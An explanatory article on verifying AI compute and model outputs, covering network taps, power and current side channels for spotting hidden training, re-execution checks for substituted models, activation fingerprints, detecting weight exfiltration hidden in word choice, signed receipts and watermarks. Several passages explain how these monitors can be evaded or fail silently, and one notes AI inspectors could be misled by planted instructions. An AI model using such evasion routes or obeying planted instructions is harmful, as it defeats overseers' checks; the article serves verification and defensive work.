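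2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small pieces in which networks send data. It doesn't know where the request begins or ends.
3. The hashes leave over a glass fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same hashes. Both store them and note when they arrived.
4. The prover computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the plaintext, meaning the traffic itself, and a list of which hashes belong to which request.
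5. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the traffic behind them.
6. The prover delivers the plaintext, and the settings needed to repeat the work, to an isolated facility in its own data centre. The facility holds at least three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third.
7. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes, pieces the request together, runs the declared model on it again and compares the answer with the one that left the unit. It then checks whether the agreement allows that model and that use.
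8. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

The verifier learns whether the request complied with the agreement but never sees the contract. Unless something is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes that the clusters checked.

This is an elaborate system for producing one summary. Cankaya justifies it by arguing that totals, such as a model's training compute, are not enough to check whether an operator followed rules on which models it may run and for what purposes. Evidence about individual requests can be used to check compliance with almost any rule, including rules that the parties add later.

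The tap is deliberately simple, with no programmable software and no ability to interpret the traffic, so an attacker has few flaws to exploit. The complicated software runs in the isolated facility, where the verifier can improve it without touching the taps. Improvements will probably be needed, because the last check in step 7 can require judgement. The verifier can use a list to check whether a model is approved, but not to decide whether a chemistry question was part of an attempt to make a weapon. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors, though the text they inspect could contain instructions meant to mislead them.

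Running the model again also takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to check thoroughly. Each side can use a small, simple computer to control an ordinary AI chip. The computer sends the chip the request but not the answer the prover recorded, so a compromised chip has to do the computation to pass the check.

A dishonest verifier could exploit the requirement that the clusters agree by programming its own cluster to disagree on purpose. The verifier would learn one bit (a yes or a no) about the prover's secrets from each disagreement. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before someone investigates the cluster.

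### Glass that both sides can inspect

Rival governments may not trust each other's chips, and inspection doesn't solve this, because a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to see. Researchers have shown that this can be done by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding any circuits. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

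In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own chips, and the only parts both sides need to trust contain no logic. The main one is the fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into two. Both sides can examine splitters under a microscope, or pull one out of service without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The verifier wants to use its own tap, because a tap made by the prover might leave traffic out. The prover worries that the verifier's tap will send out secrets along with the hashes. The splitter in step 3 gives the prover a copy of whatever the tap sends, so the prover can compare it with the hashes it has computed itself.

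A malicious tap could still hide information in the timing of its signals or in small variations of the light. To prevent this, the prover adds a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random moments. Because the prover's relay could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device for comparison.

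The verifier's challenges enter the isolated facility over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The prover can also use splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

All this fails if data can bypass the fibres, for instance through a hidden radio or as a signal on the power line. Cankaya therefore assumes guards, inspections, shielding and sensors, and aims to keep secret transmissions from the prover's servers below about a thousand bits per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At that rate, sending out the 810-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights from the first section would take about 205 years. The isolated facility needs stricter protection, because the verifier's computers there handle the prover's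 secrets and leaking even a few bits could matter. The design therefore depends on people on site guarding a building, which is a more familiar problem than trusting a chip.

Training is harder to monitor this way than inference because a training run can spread over the whole cluster, and its chips exchange far more data with one another than they send outside. A verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the fast internal cables, probably recording only random samples of their traffic. Engineers at Amodo Design, a British company, are testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

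### A gateway for the whole data centre

Cankaya and colleagues presented a related device at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. They suggest placing it just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so that it handles plaintext.

The gateway hashes the contents of every packet in both directions, but not the headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. Some header fields can take arbitrary values and could carry hidden messages, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule.

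Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, so each side's generator commits to a number and reveals it only after both have committed. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

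The parties also have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Suppose the number is 150, each packet carries one token, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so answering a challenge to that hash means repeating the computation for both answers. Smaller groups would require less repeated computation per challenge but more stored hashes. One hash a month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month's computation.

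Groups that are too small would also let the verifier guess the contents, as it could with the unsalted records described earlier. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so hashes of single tokens in predictable formatting would hide nothing. A fast Bitcoin-mining chip computes about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, a chip that hashed these packets as fast could try every sequence of up to

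log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

The prover has to store everything the gateway hashes for as long as the verifier may ask for it. For a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and a service that wraps every token in 200 bytes of formatting, a year's answers come to

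100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes,

or 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Their figure leaves out servers, electricity and spare copies. On the other hand, most of the data is formatting that software could regenerate. Storing each token as a three-byte number would reduce the answers to about 19 petabytes, although the prompts, which the estimate treats as negligible, would then probably need more space than the answers.

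Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. That seems plausible for a prototype, since companies already sell most of the components and other researchers have built fast devices that clean up packet headers. But the complete gateway is untested. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second.

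The gateway can detect the results of hidden work as they leave, but not the work itself. That may be enough to catch a secretly trained model. Copying out its weights would create a lot of traffic that the prover couldn't explain, and if the prover ran the model in the same building, its answers wouldn't match those of any declared model. But the gateway offers little protection against a hidden job whose result fits into a few words.

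Large results could also leak if the verifier cannot repeat the model's answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the small differences the verifier must then accept could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 busy chips could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Cankaya's later draft includes an optional check on the servers themselves. The verifier fills their memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. If the servers return the right pieces quickly enough, they are holding the verifier's data and have no room for an undeclared model. But the check interrupts ordinary work for tens of minutes if it covers only the fast memory of a group of servers, and for hours if it includes their disks.

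### Why a power meter cannot count operations

A verifier can look for hidden work without interrupting anything by measuring electricity, because every operation uses some, whether or not its result leaves the building. Each chip's power draw is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter measures only power, including overhead from cooling and idle circuits. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so many low-energy operations can use as much power as fewer high-energy ones.

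This uncertainty limits what the verifier can conclude. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 70 to 100 megawatt-hours, and the meter shows 100. The declared work may have used all of it, or hidden work may have used up to 30. The amount of hidden work is at most those 30 megawatt-hours divided by the lowest possible energy per operation, or less if the chips didn't have time for that much.

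Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on NVIDIA's A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter and an operator that really did the declared work. In the worst case, the reading still could not rule out hidden operations amounting to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity for operations of the declared kind. The figure can exceed 100 because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than others. Real hardware may not be able to reach this cautious upper limit, but they also found that an operator could hide at least 41 per cent. The upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent if the verifier could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and further restrictions applied.

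A large run could still go undetected. The cluster of 16,384 H100 chips in the previous section could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at its full listed speed. If the 5.9 per cent figure also held for H100s, up to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP of that work could be hidden from power readings, and the hidden work could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

Power readings from a meter outside the building are even harder to interpret if they show only the total. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts does not identify a building as an AI data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had more success in their simulations of whole data centres, described in the first section, because they used how the load changed over time instead of its size.

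### The electrical pattern of training

Training also produces a rhythm in the current drawn by individual chips. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which inference doesn't need to do. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its current dips briefly.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded this pattern on an NVIDIA H200 by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the chip's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. They trained software on recordings of some of the models, then tested whether it could classify recordings of others as training,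 inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common class.

Nearly all the useful signal was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, so the sensors don't have to be fast. Cutting the measurements from about 10 million per second to 38,000 only lowered accuracy to about 95 per cent. Operators might also accept slower sensors more easily. Other researchers have used physical measurements to work out a model's design and even its weights, so an operator has good reason to object to a rival's fast sensor.

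The recordings were simpler than real use in two ways. The inference consisted only of reading prompts, without generating answers token by token. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, but a large run can take longer than five seconds between updates, and OPEN-1B, the repeatable model described earlier, typically took 28 seconds.

Engineers can get similar evidence without attaching anything, if they trust the chip's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran training, inference and other work on nine types of NVIDIA chip for about 117 chip-hours, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Their software misclassified about 3 per cent of non-training work as training, so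 in a data centre with 100,000 chips and no training, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment.

Current chips don't protect these counters from tampering, so a verifier cannot yet rely on the method against a dishonest operator. But a cloud company controls the machines its customers rent, so it could use the counters now to look for customers who train models without permission.

Both pairs of researchers also tested disguised training and detected most of it. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 per cent when the work was spread over several chips, the case that matters most for large models. But detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise when it was new to their software. Gargiulo and Kulp's software caught 48 to 88 per cent of training under a similar disguise, and at least 98 per cent after they added a test for the dip in current. The disguises they tried slowed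 training by 28 to 69 per cent.

### Listening for anything undeclared

Software trained to recognise AI training may miss training disguised in a way its developers did not anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by using a monitor trained only on the declared workload, which flags anything sufficiently different. The monitor therefore needs no examples of hidden training.

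Kimpson clamped a coil to one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating answers, reading prompts and idling. The monitor was trained on recordings of this work to score how unusual any five-second stretch of current was. The threshold was chosen so that only 5 per cent of separate recordings of declared work scored above it. An alarm started when at least three of five successive scores exceeded the threshold.

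The recordings from the test day contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of these as caught because an alarm was already on when they began. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating answers, but that period was too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many in a large data centre, where 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A large hidden run would probably set off many alarms together, so a verifier might be able to ignore isolated ones, but Kimpson's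 experiment used only one chip and could not test this.

An alarm is also less specific than one from software that recognises training, because it shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

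### Loud and silent failure

The monitor can be no better than its reference, the recordings of declared work that it learns from and that set its threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when these are incomplete:

| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all the declared work | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Includes only the generating of answers | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
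| The monitor learned only from the generating of answers, but idling also helped set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None | Silent |

The loud failure is a nuisance, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. In the silent case, the monitor had not been trained on idling, so idle recordings got high scores. Those recordings also helped set the threshold, raising it so far that hidden training scored below it too. The verifier could not distinguish this monitor from a working one that had detected nothing.

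A verifier can tell a working monitor from a silent one with a positive control. The verifier gives the monitor a recording known to be of training and checks whether the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged 100 per cent of such recordings, and the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent.

But the control tests only whether the monitor can detect training like that in the control. Ordinary training looks very different from declared work, but some hidden training looks much more like it. If the threshold is slightly too high, the monitor may catch ordinary training and miss training that resembles declared work. This happened in one of Kimpson's tests, in which training had got into the reference. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed all of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, so a verifier who relied on the control would have concluded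 that the monitor was working.

Even with a complete reference, the lowest score of that hidden run was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Different recordings of the same declared work might have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641. A useful control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training might, and the verifier has to guess how close that is. The verifier still needs examples of hidden training to test the monitor, though not to train it.

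The verifier needs to supervise the recording of the reference, because the operator controls the chip on which it is made. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor on declared work not used in the reference. One day is not enough, because with references made from a few minutes of a single run, the monitor flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run but 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson's operator ran one small model, whereas a real operator may run dozens and replace them every few months. Each new kind of declared work would need its own witnessed recording, followed by another round of controls.

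## Checking which model produced an output

A power sensor may show that a chip is running a language model, but not which one. The isolated facility in Cankaya's design checks which model ran by running the declared model again. Any company that holds a model's weights can do the same on a smaller scale.

A provider can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it promised, such as a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter but usually lowers quality somewhat. Honest mistakes can do similar damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. When Moonshot AI tested other companies that served its Kimi K2 model, some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to its own version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. Anthropic disclosed a fault that had gone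 undetected for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

### What the record must hold

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A separate program, the sampler, then uses random numbers to pick one of them. To repeat the choice, a verifier needs everything that went into both stages:

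| Item | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| The prompt as the model received it | Providers often add instructions and formatting that the customer never sees |
| Model version, number format and software version | A quantised or updated model gives different scores |
| Sampling settings | The temperature sets how much the random numbers count, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens |
| Random seed | It determines the random numbers |
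| Output tokens | The verifier compares its own choices with them |

Some providers speed up generation by letting a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. A record of such output would also have to show what happened to each token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for this case but have not tested it.

A verifier needs the seed to tell a model's real answers from the many fabricated ones that the model might plausibly have given. With the seed, there is usually only one right token at each step.

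### A three-token example

Suppose a customer asks about the weather and the record contains the answer "Clear and cold", one token per word. A common type of sampler calculates

total = score + temperature × random number

for every token and picks the highest total. The table uses invented numbers, a temperature of 1 and only the two leading candidates at each step.

| Step | Candidate | Score | Random number | Total |
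|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 2.10 | 0.85 | 2.95 |
| 1 | Grey | 2.60 | −0.20 | 2.40 |
| 2 | and | 3.40 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| 2 | but | 1.90 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| 3 | cold | 1.71 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| 3 | cool | 1.30 | 0.92 | 2.22 |

The verifier derives the same random numbers from the seed and runs the model to get the scores. It makes the same choices at steps 1 and 2. At step 3, its chip rounds slightly differently, as also happens in training, so "cold" scores 1.70 and "cool" scores 1.31. The totals are now 2.22 and 2.23, so the verifier would have picked "cool".

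The size of the mismatch suggests that it is innocent. Karvonen and colleagues measure it as

gap = verifier's total for its own choice − verifier's total for the recorded token,

which here is 0.01. If the provider had secretly used another model and recorded "windy", to which the verifier gave a total of 0.90, the gap would be 1.33. When the two sides agree, the gap is zero.

The verifier feeds the whole recorded answer to the model in one pass and gets the scores for every position, each based on the recorded tokens before it. It doesn't generate its own continuation from "cool", because everything after that word might differ from the recorded answer. The single pass is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

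Most services cannot yet guarantee an identical answer each time they run the same prompt, so verifiers usually cannot rely on the simpler check of requiring an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, even though the sampler always chose the highest-scoring token. The lab also showed that fixing the order of arithmetic in software removes much of this variation if the hardware stays the same. But providers use many kinds of chips and software, so verifiers will probably have to tolerate small differences for some time.

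### How many tokens a verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. They report that more than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens exactly match the verifier's. The figure was about 99 per cent for the two smaller models, but only 95 to 97 per cent for some honest set-ups of the largest.

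A dishonest provider's tokens would also match most of the time, because one token is often far more likely than the rest. Models quantised to 4 bits still matched on 92 or 93 per cent of tokens, and those run with the wrong seed matched on 76 to 85 per cent. The verifier therefore has to average the gaps over many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table gives the chance that a batch from an altered set-up looks more suspicious than an honest batch of the same size, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

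| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | Nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantised the weights to 4 bits | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 53% | 62% | 77% |

Checking 10,000 tokens should cost a few cents, since generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in sampling temperature.

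The table leaves out the result for the honest provider of Qwen3-30B-A3B when it ran different inference software from the verifier's. Only 95 per cent of its tokens matched, compared with 96 per cent for the provider that cut its working memory to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this software from their main comparison and argue that users must decide how much variation to accept. That is reasonable, but the two sides must then agree beforehand on which software counts as honest. Otherwise a provider could blame any mismatch on its software.

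Using the seed also makes evasion harder. A provider running a quantised model can adjust the temperature until its tokens look as probable, on average, as those of the real model. This adjustment made a test that ignored the seed little better than guessing, but the test that used the seed remained accurate.

The verdict applies to a batch of tokens, not a single answer, so it is harder to catch a provider that only occasionally substitutes another model. In a related test, a simulated fault made the sampler choose at random between the two leading tokens 1 per cent of the time. Averaging the gaps did not reveal the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the largest gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. A verifier would probably want to calculate several such scores.

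### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can give the verifier more evidence by saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce the scores. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider take the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and encode them in a 258-byte fingerprint. The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them less. For a billion tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, the fingerprints would take up about 8 gigabytes, compared with 8 terabytes for all the activations in that layer.

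Ong and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B) and detect hidden instructions added to the prompt, such as always to praise tacos. It made no errors. They had set the threshold after studying error figures from these same experiments, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the margin was wide. The threshold was 38 of the 128 values differing in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude). At most 28 differed in honest runs, and at least 67 differed with altered prompts. Making a fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking took 81 milliseconds, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes minutes.

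Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect difficulty detecting minor changes to a prompt or slight further training. Karvonen and colleagues developed a different fingerprint that compresses all the activations in a layer by random projection. It detected 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens, and the 8-bit working memory from about 16 tokens.

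A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could let a small model write the answer, then run the promised model over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would then have to do the computation it wanted to avoid. But by their figures, processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the trick might still save money. Cankaya suggests mixing numbers supplied by the verifier into the fingerprints in real time. This would stop a provider from making up the fingerprints later, but not from running the promised model over the small model's text immediately.

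*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a model by reinforcement learning on attempts generated by computers whose owners it had no reason to trust. Its validators can check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the attempts were generated, and they check the token sampling separately. They can save more work by checking only a random sample of the attempts. They pay for valid work and penalise invalid work. This partly solves the problem, raised earlier, of verifying training data that a model writes during its own training.

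### Hidden messages in the choice of words

Re-running answers can also expose an intruder who has taken over an inference server and is smuggling out the model's weights by encoding them in the wording of the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every request and answer with the seed, the model release and the code version, then re-running a random sample on a separate server.

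In experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 30 billion weights, rounding left more than one acceptable choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens. If each of those tokens had two acceptable options, an answer could carry at most 0.02 hidden bits per token on average, compared with almost 18 if an intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. An intruder might hide more by finding prompts that leave more choices open.

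For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report reducing the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A million checks would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

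The scheme assumes that nobody has tampered with the log or the checking server and that the intruder cannot predict the sample. A company can meet these conditions to protect itself. The scheme is less useful to customers who want to check the company, because the company controls the log, the server and the sample.

### What customers can check for themselves

Customers can re-run the answers themselves if the model's weights are public. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero so that no random seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but at least part of the difference had an innocent cause, since Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt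 format. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by using the real model only when the temperature is zero.

If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: given two sets of answers to the same prompts, did they come from the same distribution? One of their tests measures how similar the answers are, for example by the share of positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculates

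difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

Suppose two answers from the official service agree at 60 per cent of positions on average, two answers from a reseller agree at 62 per cent, and an answer from the official service agrees with one from the reseller at 50 per cent. Adding the first two figures and subtracting twice the third gives a difference of 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.00 = 0.22. It would be close to zero if both used the same model. The customer can find out how large a difference chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating many times.

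*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed significantly from the official models' answers. A separate method, which identifies models by their characteristic responses, also pointed to a mismatch. This agreement matters because testing many combinations of service and model can produce false alarms by chance. The audit covered eight combinations and used four sets of questions. If every combination took all four tests at the usual 5 per cent level, one or two false alarms would be expected among the 32 results even if every service supplied the models it claimed to offer.

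*Real Money, Fake Models* acknowledges that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled answers. A service that recognised the test questions could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Statistical tests can also miss small changes to a model. Karvonen and colleagues report that another such test, which compares each answer with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, could not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation.

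The comparison also depends on having genuine answers from the official service, so a customer can use it to check a reseller but not the original developer. Some developers let customers set the seed, and Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's service thousands of such requests. The answers diverged at only a few positions. That shows the service is fairly consistent, but it would be equally consistent if it always ran a cheaper model.

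### Signed receipts

A customer who disputes an answer can't prove that its saved copy is unedited. A signed receipt would help. The provider hashes the request and the response, puts both hashes in a short file with the model's name and the time, and signs the file. Anyone with the provider's public key can then confirm that the provider issued that response to that request.

Several proposed receipt formats exist as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. One is *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an individual's proposal that has no standing as a standard and expires on 9 February 2027. Its receipt covers less than the one just described. It contains a hash of the request, the model's name and whether the request went through to the model, but no hash of the response. It could help to prove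 that a provider blocked a question, but not what the model answered. Chueayen mentions a related draft that does cover the output, along with evidence from secure hardware about the software that ran.

Much of the draft deals with making the same data always produce the same hash. One program might write a temperature as 1 and another as 1.0, which would change the hash, so Chueayen fixes the number format, the spacing and the order of the fields. The verifier must get the public key separately, because a forger could put their own key in the receipt. Short requests are a privacy risk because the hash has no salt, so an outsider could guess the text and check each guess against the hash. A provider can prevent this by mixing in a secret key, but then outsiders can no longer check the hash.

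A valid signature shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show which model computed the answer, because the provider fills in the model's name. If the provider serves a 4-bit copy and signs the name of the full model, the signature is still valid. The provider also chooses the time on the receipt. Chueayen allows each receipt to include a hash of the previous one, so someone who follows the whole series can detect later deletions, but a provider can still leave a decision out from the start.

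A receipt would be more useful if it also covered the seed, the sampling settings and a hash of the weights, because an auditor with access to the model could then repeat the computation. If the result didn't match, the provider could not deny having produced the answer. One short answer would rarely be enough for this check, because detecting even 4-bit quantisation takes hundreds of tokens. Customers of a closed model cannot run the check themselves, but they could save their receipts for an auditor who can.

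## Signed labels, watermarks and model signatures

A receipt helps only the people who have it. Most people who see an AI-generated video on social media never dealt with the company whose model made it, so they have only the file. Some records can travel with the file: a signed label in its metadata, a watermark in its content or, if the file contains a model, a signature covering the weights.

### Content Credentials

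The main standard for signed labels is Content Credentials. It comes from an industry coalition known as C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The record itself is a manifest, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines as a bundle of statements about a file with a signature over them. Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street:

1. The generator writes a few statements, called assertions, such as which tool made the picture and that the tool was an AI model.
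2. It hashes the picture, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and adds the hash as another assertion. This ties the manifest to that picture.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short claim and signs the claim with the company's private key. An outside service can add a signed time.
4. It stores the assertions, the claim and the signature in the file. Software that edits the picture later can add a new manifest and keep the old one as history.

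To check the picture, a program finds the latest manifest and tests its signature, the signed time and whether the issuer has withdrawn the company's certificate. It then compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim, does the same for any earlier manifests, and hashes the picture again. If a single pixel has changed since the signing, the new hash won't match the original.

A valid result shows who signed the manifest and that the file still matches it. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains that a valid result doesn't prove that the assertions are accurate, that nothing happened before the first signature or that the signer deserves trust. For example, a camera that signs its pictures would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A forger can also hide where a picture came from without breaking the signature, because deleting the manifest leaves an ordinary picture.

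### How a text watermark works

A watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the content. In text, it is a slight pattern in the choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, divides such a scheme into a source of random seeds, a rule for choosing the next token and a score for detecting the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude models use a version of it.

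Suppose a model has written "The sky this morning was" and gives "grey" a probability of 60 per cent and "overcast" 40 per cent. SynthID-Text holds a small knockout tournament between candidate words. With only two candidates and one round, it would go like this:

1. The program draws two candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities. Both may be the same word.
2. It combines a secret key with the last few words to give every possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
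3. If one candidate has a 1 and the other a 0, the program writes the one with the 1. Otherwise it picks either.

If "overcast" has the 1 and "grey" the 0, the program writes "overcast" unless both draws were "grey", which raises the chance of "overcast" from 40 to 64 per cent. After different preceding words, the key may reverse these values, and the chance falls to 16 per cent. The average of 64 and 16 is 40, so over many texts the model uses "overcast" as often as it would without the watermark.

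A detector that has the key can work out the number for each word in a text and count the 1s. In text written without the key, about half the words have a 1. In watermarked text,

share of 1s = 0.50 + 0.25 × chance that the two candidates differ.

If the candidates differ 40 per cent of the time on average, the share is 60 per cent. The table treats each word as one token and shows how often unmarked text would reach the same count by chance.

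| Length of text | 1s expected without the watermark | 1s expected with it | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |

The pattern is weaker where the model has little choice, as in computer code or factual statements. If the candidates differ only 10 per cent of the time, a 200-token text would have about 105 tokens with a 1, and unmarked text has at least that many about a quarter of the time. SynthID-Text strengthens the signal by using more candidates and rounds, but it still needs text of some length.

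A detected watermark shows that the model probably chose many of the words, but a person may still have written the original draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but agrees that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

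### Who can run a detector

Only someone with the key, or with access to a service that has it, can look for a watermark. This became much easier for pictures, video and sound on 7 October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The detector recognises files marked by Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow.

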